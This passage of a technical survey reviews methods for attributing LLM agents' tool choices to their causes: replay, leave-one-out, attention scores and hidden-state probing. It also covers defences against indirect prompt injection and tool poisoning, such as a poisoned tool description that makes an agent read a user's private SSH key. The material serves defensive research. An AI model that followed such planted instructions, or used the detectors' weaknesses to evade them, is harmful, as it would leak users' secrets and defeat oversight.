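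*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of descriptions while controlling the history of earlier calls. The researchers trained a model to rewrite tool descriptions, left the schemas unchanged, and gave GPT-4.1 requests from StableToolBench, a benchmark built on real web tools. They ran the correct tool at each step regardless of which one GPT-4.1 picked, so an early mistake couldn't affect later steps. On requests that needed several steps, GPT-4.1 got every step right 44.6% of the time with the rewritten descriptions and 33.5% with the originals.

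That gain of 11 points overstates the change in a typical call, because a request fails if any step is wrong. If every request had three independent steps, an increase in per-step accuracy from about 69% to 76% would produce the same gain. A step also counts as correct only if the call runs successfully, so some of the gain may come from better arguments. In the paper's example, an agent looking up when Newton published the law of gravitation passes the law's name to a tool that needs the book's title, and a clearer description corrects this. The researchers rewrote all the descriptions together, so the result doesn't show the effect of rewriting any single one.

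### Running the agent forward from one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks for the step that caused a run to fail. The software restores the exact state before a step, including the tool definitions and message history, then has the model choose again and lets the agent finish the run. It repeats this many times and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original run.

Redoing one step also redoes every step after it, which can make an irrelevant early step look important. Suppose a three-step run fails only if the model makes a bad choice at step two, which it does half the time. Restarting a failed run from step one or step two fixes it half the time, because the model chooses again at step two. Restarting from step three never fixes it. Shah therefore assigns the failure to the latest step at which choosing again has a statistically clear effect, which here is step two.

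Experiments on descriptions face the same problem, so runs with an edited description need a comparison group of fresh runs with the original.

Shah tested the method on small artificial processes with known causes. In one, the method found the decisive middle step. In another, it gave nearly equal Shapley values, 0.44 and 0.45, to two steps that caused a failure only together. The software could also be used to test tool descriptions, because it can edit the prompt at a chosen step, but these experiments tested the agent's own steps.

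*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a related method that replaces one step of a failed run with an alternative, re-executes the later steps and checks whether the agent now succeeds. This identifies a change that would have repaired the run, but the changed step may not be the one that went wrong, since a good later step can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a method called C3 does something similar for groups of agents by holding constant the history before one agent's decision and sampling alternatives to that decision.

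### AttriGuard's replay of a single step

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the next call by replaying the run with the agent's earlier actions fixed. The system defends against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a tool returns. It tests whether a call depends on how these tool results steer the model. The researchers chose replay over asking the agent for its reasons because a manipulated model may invent a justification.

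Before the agent executes a call, AttriGuard does the following:

1. Copy the user's request and all the agent's earlier actions word for word.
2. Replace the earlier tool results with weakened versions.
3. Ask the same model for its next action.
4. Execute the original call only if it survives, meaning that the replay produces a sufficiently similar one.

Without the first step, small, harmless differences in planning would build up over the replay, and a different call at step five might result from an unrelated choice at step two.

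He and colleagues have a language model rewrite the tool results in up to three stages rather than delete them, because the agent needs facts they contain, such as a recipient's address. The first stage turns structured data into ordinary sentences. The second turns direct instructions into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". The third, which the standard setting leaves out, weakens claims that one action makes another necessary. Because the rewriting keeps most of the information, the comparison measures the effect of forceful or command-like text.

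A call fails the survival test if the replay contains no call to the same tool. It passes if the replay contains a call to that tool with the same arguments, ignoring formatting. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task, given the calls in the replay.

In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, requiring an exact match lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 70.6% to 64.7%. These percentages would fit a test of 34 tasks, which would make the difference only two tasks. But exact matching also lowered completion during attacks, from 67.0% to 63.0%, and did not block more of the attacks.

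The judge's question suits a security system better than a causal study. A call can pass because it is reasonable, even if the model would have made a different one without the original tool results. A researcher interested in causes should ask only whether the two calls do the same thing.

A single replay is also noisy. Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer travel tasks with AttriGuard, even without an attack. These tasks took up to 18 calls. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's tendency to choose differently from one replay to the next.

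### CausalArmor's comparison of two influences

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) defends against the same attacks using leave-one-out scores. Before an agent takes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a message or writing a file, the system calculates this score for the user's request and for each tool result. The request usually has the highest score in a normal run. In a successful attack, the tool result with the hidden instructions scores far higher than the request, whose score often falls close to zero.

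In the standard setting, CausalArmor raises an alarm if any tool result scores higher than the request. A stricter setting also flags results that score below the request but within a chosen margin. Kim and colleagues divide each score by the number of tokens in the proposed action so that the margin is comparable across short and long actions. This doesn't change which text scores highest for a particular action, because all the scores for that action are divided by the same number.

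This comparison can rank only the texts that CausalArmor removes, and CausalArmor treats tool definitions as trusted and always leaves them in the prompt. If a persuasive description made the agent choose one email tool over another, the user's request could still get the highest score, because without the request the agent would have no reason to send an email. MindGuard, another defence, does examine tool descriptions, but it uses attention weights instead of removing text.

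The probabilities needed to calculate the scores are often unavailable for commercial models, so Kim and colleagues use a smaller model, usually Gemma 3 12B. In their tests, this blocked attacks on agents running other models, but that doesn't show that the scores match those of the model making the choice. The smaller model may detect hidden commands well and still differ from the agent's model in which of two ordinary tools it would choose.

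CausalArmor also shows how a text can keep influencing an agent through the agent's earlier reasoning. After cleaning a suspicious tool result, the system hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it. When the researchers left that reasoning visible, the average rate of successful attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. Similarly, if a tool description prompted a model to write "I should always check the weather first", that sentence stays in the history even after the description is edited.

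### Scoring steps and then sentences

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for the causes of any action, including successful and harmless ones. They split the history into components, such as a user message, a tool result or a piece of reasoning, and reveal these to the model one at a time:

gain of component i = log P(action | components 1 to i) − log P(action | components 1 to i − 1)

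In one case, the researchers told a financial assistant to be extremely frugal, but it recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

The gain depends on the order of events. If two tool results contain the same fact, the earlier result gets most of the credit, but if the model needs two facts together, the later one gets most of it. This formula gives the first component no score because nothing comes before it. That component is the opening prompt, which usually contains the tool descriptions, so they usually get no score either.

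Within the components that have large gains, Qian and colleagues score sentences by adding two quantities. "Drop" is the sentence's leave-one-out score. "Hold" is the log-probability given the sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the full history up to and including that component. The log-probability for the full history cancels in the sum, leaving:

sentence score = log P(action | the sentence alone) − log P(action | everything except the sentence)

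This helps when a description repeats itself. In the earlier weather description, either of two sentences was enough for a call probability of 0.9, and neither gave 0.2. If we add an irrelevant third sentence and keep the rest of the prompt in place, leave-one-out gives all three sentences zero. The combined score gives the two useful sentences zero and the irrelevant one −1.5, so it ranks them correctly, although a score of zero doesn't mean that a sentence had no effect.

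The researchers tested the method on eight runs they designed and generated with Llama 3.1 70B. Five people marked the sentences they thought contributed most to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method ranked a correct sentence first in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those figures fit 15 and 13 successes out of 16, a difference of only two cases. The comparison began after the method had chosen the important components, so it did not test that choice. It also measured agreement with human readers rather than how the agent behaved without those sentences.

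### Two benchmarks and their correct answers

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a much larger test, with 1,351 recorded runs. Each run has exactly one component labelled as the primary cause of the agent's final behaviour. Language models helped write and check the labels, and people reviewed them. The table shows how often two simple methods ranked the labelled component first.

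| Behaviour to explain | Gain as the history unfolds | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Action that serves the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All runs | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Both methods did worse when other components separated the labelled cause from the behaviour. In these cases, for actions that served the user's task, leave-one-out found the labelled cause 12.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the gain method. This is possibly because the label often names the user's request, while later reasoning and calls already contain the plan, so removing the request from a complete history may barely affect the next call. If so, leave-one-out correctly measures the effect on the next call, while the label describes what started the whole run.

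In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) point out that different parts of one action can have different sources. An airline agent may cancel a booking because of a company policy but take the booking number from the user's message. Their benchmark, A3Bench, contains 1,396 questions about particular aspects of an action, such as which policy it followed or where a value came from.

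GPT-5.6 proposed the answers, and people checked and refined them. Two reviewers agreed in 97.2% of their judgments on 109 questions both examined. Across the whole benchmark, at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the questions, always because another source was also plausible. The reviewers settled these by discussion.

### Whether a primary cause is a counterfactual fact

By replaying an agent without a certain message, researchers can estimate whether the agent would have made the same call. Neither benchmark's labels come from such replays. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations, and Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that their labels describe the visible record, not the causes inside the model.

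An A3Bench example shows the difference. An agent looks up an old order, finds the ZIP code 77242, and uses it first to change the address on one order and then to update the customer's account. The correct answer for the source of the code is the original lookup. But if a researcher deleted only that lookup, the model could still copy the code from the intervening call, so the final call may no longer depend on having the lookup in the prompt.

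Choosing a single primary cause also requires a judgment that replay can't supply. A call may depend on the user's request, a tool's description and an earlier result, so that removing any one of them prevents it. All three are then counterfactual causes, and which one an annotator calls "primary" depends on what they consider unusual, important or blameworthy.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues also calculated attributions for runs by a Qwen3.5-9B agent, using both that model and others. Two Granite models reproduced the agent's actions less accurately than Qwen3.5-9B did, yet their attributions ranked the labelled sources higher. A high score on this benchmark is therefore good evidence that a method can trace information through a record, but weak evidence that it finds what caused a particular model to act.

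### Applying these methods to tool descriptions

Most of these studies tested something other than tool descriptions:

| Study | Text or step tested | Tests tool descriptions separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Descriptions of all tools, rewritten together | Yes |
| Shah | The agent's own steps | No |
| He and colleagues | Tool results | No |
| Kim and colleagues | User's request and tool results | No |
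| Qian and colleagues | User messages, memory, tool results and the agent's own steps | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Whole components, including instructions, memory and tool results | No |
| Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues | Policies, messages, tool calls and results | No |

The closest case in the benchmarks is a refusal labelled as caused by the description of a malicious skill (a skill is a set of instructions that an agent can load). The label came from annotation, and the researchers don't report replaying the run with a different description.

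To test a description's effect on one recorded call, a researcher would need the exact prompt for that step. Its tool list may differ from the one at the start of the run, because some agents load tools as they go. The researcher would then replay the step many times with the original description and many times with an edited one, keeping the history, the tool's name and schema, and the other tools unchanged. A replay would count as matching the recorded choice if the model called the same tool, even with different arguments.

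Following AttriGuard's use of weakened texts, researchers could edit a tool description to remove commands such as "always use this first" and claims of superiority, while keeping the tool's function, inputs and limits. Comparing the model's choices under the original and edited descriptions would measure the effect of the persuasive wording alone.

When the model's earlier reasoning repeats the tool description, researchers can leave that reasoning in to measure the description's effect on the next call with the full history fixed. They can also hide it in both conditions to measure how much the model relies on the description when it can't read its own earlier paraphrase. Earlier calls to the same tool are harder to hide because the agent may need their results.

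Measuring the whole-run effect requires fresh runs from the start. Simulated tools are preferable because an edited description may lead to calls that have no recorded result, and repeating real calls could send an email or make a payment again. Whole runs also require more model replies. By the earlier estimate, detecting a change from 0.72 to 0.80 takes about 880 samples, which means 880 replies for a single step but 8,800 for runs of ten steps.

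The researcher can also replay the call under each description, using histories from both sets of runs. This gives a probability for each of the four combinations of history and description, including the three probabilities in the formula for the whole-run effect. The researcher can then tell how much of a description's influence comes from its text in the current prompt and how much comes from what the agent did earlier because of it.

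## Attention to tool descriptions as evidence

Replaying a call with edits takes extra runs of the model, and each edit puts the model in a slightly different situation from the one the developer wants to explain. Attention weights avoid both problems because the model computes them while producing the original call. Anyone running an open-weight model can look up how much attention went to each tool description. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose these weights, so the evidence comes mostly from small open models.

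### From token weights to one score

An attention head gives each token its own weight, so a researcher has to combine many weights into one number per tool. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen adds up the weights of all the tokens in a tool's definition and averages the total over heads:

attention to s = 1/(H × |Q|) × Σ_h Σ_q Σ_k A_h(q, k)

Here s is the definition, k runs over its tokens, and A_h(q, k) is the weight that head h gives to token k when it updates token q. H is the number of heads in a layer, and Q is the set of tokens whose attention the researcher counts. Chen then averages over layers. If Q contains only the decision token, the score measures attention before the model has written anything, but if Q contains the tokens of the finished call, it also includes attention from after the choice.

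The method of combining weights can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Long description | Short description |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 60 | 10 |
| Weight of each token | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Average weight | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.00006 | 0.00016 |

Summing attention over a description's tokens favours long descriptions. Averaging corrects for length, but it penalises a long description in which only one phrase matters. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the passages in a long prompt that led to a response. It averages attention over only the five most-attended tokens in each passage.

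Attention weights can't be negative, so scores based on them don't show whether a sentence made the model more or less likely to choose a tool. A sentence that makes the tool less likely to be chosen ("It cannot book flights") can score as highly as one that makes it more likely. An attention head also multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the attended token, so a large weight on a very small vector contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

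### Attention that has little to do with the choice

Some tokens, known as attention sinks, draw attention regardless of what the text is about. The first token of a prompt is the usual example. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports average attention at different distances in several small models. In Llama-3.2-1B, a token 95 places back received 87% less attention than a token five places back. At 100 places back, attention jumped to 3.7 times the five-place figure because some of those measurements landed on the first token of the text.

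Punctuation inside a description can act as an attention sink too. Wang, Geng and colleagues found that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, and they suspect the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. Their method therefore relies on the most-attended tokens, while MindGuard, the attention-based defence, deletes some of them as noise. Each choice improved results in its own tests, so it is unclear whether a heavily attended full stop in a tool description is signal or noise.

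Position has a large effect on attention. In three of Dangal and Shakya's models, average attention fell by 82% to 92% from five places back to 80. Chen moved the correct tool around a list and measured its lead, which is the attention to its definition minus the average attention to the other tools' definitions. The lead was 0.045 when the correct tool came first, 0.027 in the middle and 0.041 at the end, yet the models chose it about equally often in all three places. A researcher comparing the tools in a single prompt could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of the descriptions.

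Using the tokens of the finished call also distorts the attention measurement. The model can write a tool's name by copying it from the list, which requires attention to the name. It then attends to that tool's schema to fill in the arguments. High attention to the called tool's definition may therefore be a result of the choice. Chen tested the effect of copying by measuring how well the correct tool's lead in attention separates right calls from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.893 using the tokens of the call and 0.877 after excluding the name tokens in both the call and the list, so copying the name explains little of the signal. The AUROC was 0.787 using only the decision token, which comes before any copying or filling in.

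Reading only the decision token's attention can miss a description's influence, because information can reach that token indirectly. In a lower layer, the tokens of the user's request may take in information from a description, and the decision token may later attend to the request while giving the description almost no attention. A technique called attention rollout is meant to trace such paths by multiplying the attention weights from layer to layer, but in Chen's tests on invented tools it predicted correct choices slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.446.

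Repetition also weakens the signal, because attention divides among passages that could each produce the same response. Wang, Geng and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction into long documents five times and counted how many of the five top-scoring passages contained it. With attention averaged over every token, 72% to 81% did, depending on the dataset. They then scored random subsets containing 40% of the passages, so that fewer copies competed, and averaged the results. Together with the five-token average, this raised the figure to between 96% and 99%. Even without these changes, attention did much better than leave-one-out, which scored only 17% to 21% because removing one copy leaves four others that can produce the same response.

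### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's output before models called tools. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights in text classifiers with two other measures of a word's importance: leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is removed, and the gradient, which estimates how much a tiny change to the word's vector would change the output. These two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. They argued that if very different weights give the same answer, a chart of the original weights can hardly be the explanation of that answer.

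Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this search treated each weight as if it could be set independently. A model uses the same parameters to compute the weights for every input, but Jain and Wallace had built a new set of weights for each example without checking whether any model would produce them. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the reply's main result was that the alternative weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones.

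The reply weakens the argument from alternative attention weights. Even if different weights would have produced the same answer, the model may still have relied on the weights it used, just as a model that could pick a weather tool from its name alone may have relied on the description. The poor agreement between attention and leave-one-out results is harder to dismiss, because removing text is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the model needed it.

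Studies of language models have found the same gap. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that forbid a model from using a certain word. Where most of the failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model obeyed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared pairs of models on yes-or-no reading questions. When the test changed from removing sentences to removing single words, the models agreed on attention about as much as before, but their median agreement on the effects of removal fell from 0.451 to 0.168. Two models can evidently attend to the same words but depend on different ones, so an open model's attention may not explain a closed model's tool call.

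Changing a model's attention gives stronger evidence than measuring it. Dangal and Shakya pushed attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation, which increased the attention those tokens received by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no reliable change in how well they used earlier text. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, and Llama-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, though that result rests on two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing without controlling it. However, there is no particular reason to expect more attention to commas to help a model use earlier text, and their intervention was weak. In OPT, it raised the average weight from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and they confirmed the increase only for tokens five places back.

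A related method is to switch off a whole attention head and check whether the output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that this gives causal evidence about the head, but cautions that one head may do several jobs and that the altered model is operating under conditions that did not occur in training. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copy the output of attention heads from one run to another and find a few heads that carry part of a tool choice.

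### MindGuard's test on malicious descriptions

The most extensive test of attention to tool descriptions comes from security research. In a tool poisoning attack, someone publishes a tool whose description contains instructions for using other tools. For example, a user asks an agent to create a directory, but an unrelated tool's description includes an instruction to read a private SSH key (a login credential) first. The model reads the key with the legitimate file-reading tool and never calls the poisoned one, so the call log doesn't show where the instruction came from.

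Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, whose subtitle differs between versions, use attention to find the source. For each call, their system builds what they call a decision dependence graph. The graph links every possible source of influence (the user's request, each tool's definition and each earlier result) to two parts of the call, the tool's name and the argument values. It then does the following:

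1. Combine the attention weights from all layers, giving the middle layers the most weight.
2. Take the 80 prompt tokens that received the most attention and discard those whose attention came almost evenly from all the output tokens, which is typical of a sink.
3. Weight each link by the sum of the squared attention weights between the source's tokens and that part of the call.
4. For every tool that the model did not call, compute an anomaly ratio.

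Squaring reduces the effect of many tiny weights. One token with a weight of 0.1 and a hundred tokens with 0.001 each have the same sum, but the single token's squared total is a hundred times as large. The anomaly ratio for an uncalled tool s is

ratio = w(s) / [ w(request) + w(called tool) ]

where w is the weight of the link. If the request has a weight of 0.2, the called tool 0.3 and some uncalled tool 0.4, the ratio is 0.8. MindGuard raises an alarm when any ratio exceeds a chosen threshold and names that tool as the source.

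The researchers ran the system on two kinds of harmless call. In the easier test, these calls came from prompts with no malicious description, so a detector could pass by checking whether one was present. In the harder test, every prompt contained a malicious description, but in the harmless cases the model had ignored it and done what the user asked. To pass this test, the detector has to pick up something that correlates with the description's effect, not just its presence.

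| Model | Hijacked calls | Calls that ignored the attack | Average precision, harder test | Average precision, clean prompts | AUROC, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68 | 744 | 93.4% | 99.4% | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 289 | 606 | 98.1% | 99.2% | 0.987 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64 | 755 | 87.1% | 97.0% | 0.963 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 343 | 580 | 92.9% | 97.9% | 0.950 |
| Phi-4, reasoning | 676 | 204 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 0.908 |
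| Mistral-7B | 87 | 571 | 81.6% | 94.4% | 0.947 |
| Gemma2-9B | 187 | 858 | 94.7% | 99.2% | 0.981 |

Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged calls that are real attacks. A detector that guessed at random would score roughly the share of attacks in the test set, which is 13% for Mistral and 77% for Phi-4. Mistral's 81.6% is therefore a bigger improvement on guessing than Phi-4's 96.8%. Phi-4 also has the worst AUROC of the seven models, a measure that doesn't depend on the share of attacks.

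Descriptions that the model ignored still drew a good deal of attention. At a threshold of 0.3, MindGuard flagged 38.9% of the calls in which Qwen3-8B had ignored the attack and 7.5% of the calls from clean prompts. At 0.9, those rates fell to 0.9% and zero, and MindGuard still caught 91.2% of the hijacked calls. In this setting, very strong attention to an uncalled tool is therefore good evidence of a hijacked call, but moderate attention isn't.

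Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that MindGuard identified the right tool in 95.5% to 100% of the attacks it detected. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, that accuracy was 97.0%, and the system detected 87.4% of attacks at a threshold of 0.9. If the accuracy is the same at that threshold, MindGuard traced about 85% of all attacks to their source. The results also depend heavily on cleaning the attention weights. Average precision for Qwen3-8B fell by 36% without the sink filter.

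A hijacked call often contains text copied from the malicious description, such as the path of the key file, so attention from the call's tokens to that description would be strong partly because of the copied text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the prompts without the malicious descriptions, and they write that attention is "not strictly causal". They also prove that calls below the threshold meet a formal security condition, but the proof defines influence as attention, so it can't show that the two are correlated. In the SSH example, the malicious description is almost certainly the cause, since nothing else in the prompt would lead a model to read a private key when asked for a new directory. If a model chose between two email tools with ordinary descriptions, nobody would know in advance what caused the choice, and a detector's success on attacks doesn't show that it would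 identify the cause.

The anomaly ratio also does not capture the effect of a tool's own description on whether the model calls it, which most of the earlier experiments measured. The called tool's definition is in the denominator. If boastful wording gets a tool called, as it did for the edited tools in the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, extra attention to that definition lowers the ratio and makes the call look safer.

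AttnTrace includes a removal check, in which Wang, Geng and colleagues deleted the five passages ranked highest by attention and ran the model again. In the simplest attack, with three malicious instructions hidden in a long document, the share of responses that followed the attacker fell from 77% to 1%. The drop establishes that the deleted passages mattered as a group, which attention scores alone could not show.

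### Attention on one tool and a call to another

Chen looked for the opposite case, where attention points to one tool and the model picks another. Chen tested three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 300 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. The scoring method described earlier determined each choice by forcing a call and taking the most probable tool name. The models chose the wrong tool in 198 of 900 cases.

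In 80% of those failures, the correct tool's definition drew more attention from the decision token than any other tool's. A random pick would have been correct 21% of the time. In only 10% of the failures, the correct tool drew less attention than the one the model picked. Chen concludes that these models usually find the right tool but go wrong later, when they turn that information into an output.

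In four out of five of these wrong calls, the most-attended definition belonged to a tool that the model hadn't chosen, so a developer couldn't reliably explain the calls by finding that definition. The attention might have been part of comparing the tools or ruling one out. It might also reflect length, because Chen's score sums attention over all of a definition's tokens, and the study doesn't report how often the longest definition received the most attention.

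When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the correct tool in 92.9% of cases, against 78.0% under forced scoring. Free writing therefore produced about 64 failures, compared with 198 under forced scoring, so in at least 134 of those 198 cases the model would have named the right tool if it had written the call freely. In those cases, attention may well have favored the tool the model would normally call, with the scoring method producing the mismatch. How often attention and choice differ in ordinary use is therefore much less certain than the 80% figure suggests.

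Chen also used attention to choose the tool. When the two most probable tool names had similar probabilities, a selector picked whichever of the top three candidates received the most attention. Accuracy under forced scoring rose from 78.0% to 89.9%, so attention contains information about the right tool that the forced scores lack. The models were still more accurate when they wrote freely, and in conversations with several steps the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points.

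### Adding attention to a tool

The study's main experiment changes attention directly. A head computes a raw score for every token and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Chen added a constant δ to the raw scores of one tool's tokens, in every head and layer. If those tokens had a share a of a head's attention before the change, and nothing else in the head changes, their new share is

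a × e^δ / (a × e^δ + 1 − a)

A tool with 2% of a head's attention gets about 13% when δ is 2, about 98% when δ is 8, and almost none when δ is −12.

As expected, four models choosing from six invented tools picked the correct one more often as its δ increased, from 19% of the time at −12 to 97% at +12. Raising δ for a wrong tool lowered that rate. The 19% figure is less informative than it looks, because hiding a tool's whole definition is nearly the same as deleting the tool, and picking one of the six names at random would give 17%. Changing δ had no effect on Phi-3.5-mini, but only because its software ignored the added constant.

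The effect depended on the layer. In two models, adding 8 in only the last quarter of the layers raised the success rate from 81.7% to 99.2%. Adding it in every layer raised the rate to only 84.2%, and adding it in either of the first two quarters reduced the probability of the correct tool. An attention score averaged over all layers therefore combines layers where more attention to a tool makes the model more likely to choose it with layers where more attention makes that less likely. MindGuard gives most weight to the middle layers, which its designers expect to process meaning, so the best layers for detecting an influence may not be those where adding attention changes the choice.

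On the Berkeley tasks, Chen compared several ways of correcting the 198 failures:

| Change | Failures corrected | Correct choices broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 78.0% |
| Boost the correct tool's whole definition | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Boost the definition without the name | 43.9% | 38.7% | 57.4% |
| Raise the score of the correct name at the output | 59.1% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
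| Move the correct tool to the top of the list | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| Put the correct tool in the list twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |

The second boost is the closest to a test of the description, although it also covers the tool's arguments. It increased attention to the text that describes the right tool, yet it corrected 87 failures and broke about 272 correct choices. Random picks would have corrected only about a fifth of the failures and broken most of the correct choices, so the effect wasn't pure disruption. Most of the full boost's benefit seems to depend on including the name, which suggests that the full boost works largely by making the name easier to copy.

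Adding 8, the boost that worked best under forced scoring, was far too strong when the models wrote freely. It cut the share of correct names from 92.9% to 20%. This may have happened because some heads were giving nearly all their attention to one definition and almost none to the user's request. Adding 2 corrected 67% of the wrong names (about 43 calls) and broke 4% of the correct ones (about 33 calls). It didn't improve accuracy on whole calls, because the gains and losses in arguments cancelled out.

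### Boosting compared with removing

Chen argues that the old objection to attention as explanation doesn't apply here, because the experiment manipulates attention instead of just reading it. This is right for the limited claim that attention weights are part of the mechanism, since extra attention to a tool's definition can change which tool the model chooses. But it doesn't establish whether the description caused the call the model made without the manipulation, which is what the developer wants to know.

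Two invented cases show how far the answers can differ:

| | Probability of the recorded call | With the description boosted | With the description blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is enough | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The description is decisive | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

In the first case, the boost raises the probability by 0.15, although the description contributed nothing to the original call. In the second, the boost barely changes the probability because the call was already almost certain, while blanking the description lowers it by 0.68. A boost measures the effect of more attention than the model gave, so it can have a large effect for a description that contributed nothing to the call and a small one for a description that the call depended on.

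To answer the developer's question, a researcher could do the opposite and block attention to the description's tokens, leave the name and schema visible, and see whether the model still makes the call. The block has to cover every token after the description and every layer, since otherwise information from the description could still reach the model's output through the request's tokens. This ablation can leave all the other text in its original position, which avoids one side effect of deleting a sentence. Chen applied negative values of δ only to whole definitions and tested the version without the name only as a boost.

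### Training attention scores to predict removals

Measuring attention takes little compute and removing text is informative, so some researchers use a limited number of removals to learn how to interpret attention weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that attention heads have different functions. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. One head gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the kicker's three goals. Two other heads gave high weights to unrelated words, and the average over all heads was highest on a token with no clear connection to the answer.

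Their method, AT2, gives each head in each layer its own coefficient θ:

score of s = Σ_layers Σ_heads θ × (attention from the response to s)

AT2 learns its coefficients using random masks, as ContextCite does, but it blocks attention to the masked parts instead of deleting them. It fits the coefficients to the response's probability under 32 masks for each of 2,000 examples. AT2 then reuses the same coefficients for all of the model's responses, whereas ContextCite fits new weights for each one.

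AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as fitting new weights to many removals for each response, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging over heads gave poor results. Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 passes through the model, but scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one pass. Leave-one-out needs 21 passes for 20 tool descriptions, so AT2 would require less total computation after about 3,000 calls.

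The coefficients may not carry over to a different kind of task. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, but they tested only question answering and summarisation. Wang, Geng and colleagues compared AT2 with plain averaging on two kinds of attack. When the attacker had hidden instructions, 86% to 95% of the passages AT2 picked were malicious, compared with 72% to 81% for averaging. When the attacker had planted false facts, averaging did better, with 75% to 87% compared with 60% to 66% for AT2. A tool description is partly a statement of fact and partly an instruction about when to use the tool, so coefficients learned on ordinary documents could do better or worse than averaging on tool descriptions.

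Training on tool choices would be safer. The random blocks should cover descriptions but leave names and schemas visible, and the scores should predict the probability of the tool's name instead of the whole call. The training set also needs to include wrong calls, because developers mostly want explanations of bad choices. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate which regions of an image a reasoning model relied on, but takes its attention data only from runs with a correct final answer. A tool-choice version trained this way would learn what attention looks like only when the model chooses well.

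Even a well-trained score only predicts the effect of removing a description, so it is best used to choose which removals to run. With 200 tools, a developer could score every description from the original run, then blank the ten highest-scoring ones one at a time. This takes 11 passes, including the original, while full leave-one-out takes 201. One more pass with the other 190 descriptions blanked together would show whether anything important was left off the shortlist.

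## Reading, patching and steering hidden states

The model predicts the next token from the decision token's final hidden state, so a tool description can affect that prediction only by changing this state. Researchers with access to an open-weight model can study hidden states with three operations:

| Operation | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicts the tool from a saved hidden state | The state contains information about the tool |
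| Patching | Copies a hidden state, or part of one, from one run into another | That state carries a difference between the two runs that affects the output |
| Steering | Adds a chosen vector to a hidden state | Moving the state in that direction can change the output |

To attribute this information to a tool description, a researcher also needs prompts that differ in that description, because none of these results shows which text the information came from.

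### Reading a tool from one vector

Wu and colleagues used all three operations to study which tool a model picks. Their prompts end partway into a tool call, at the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the decision token is the point where the model starts writing the name. For each tool, they took two or three requests that should lead to it, saved the decision token's hidden state for each, and averaged them:

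v_t = (1/n) Σⱼ hⱼ

They call v_t a tool vector. To read the tool for a new request, they find the tool vector with the highest cosine similarity to the request's hidden state. This requires no training.

They tested the method on requests from the Berkeley leaderboard and compared it with a small text encoder that received only the request, with no access to the tool list or the language model. In the table, a base model is one trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

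| Model | Correct tool in the model's own call | Correct tool read from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
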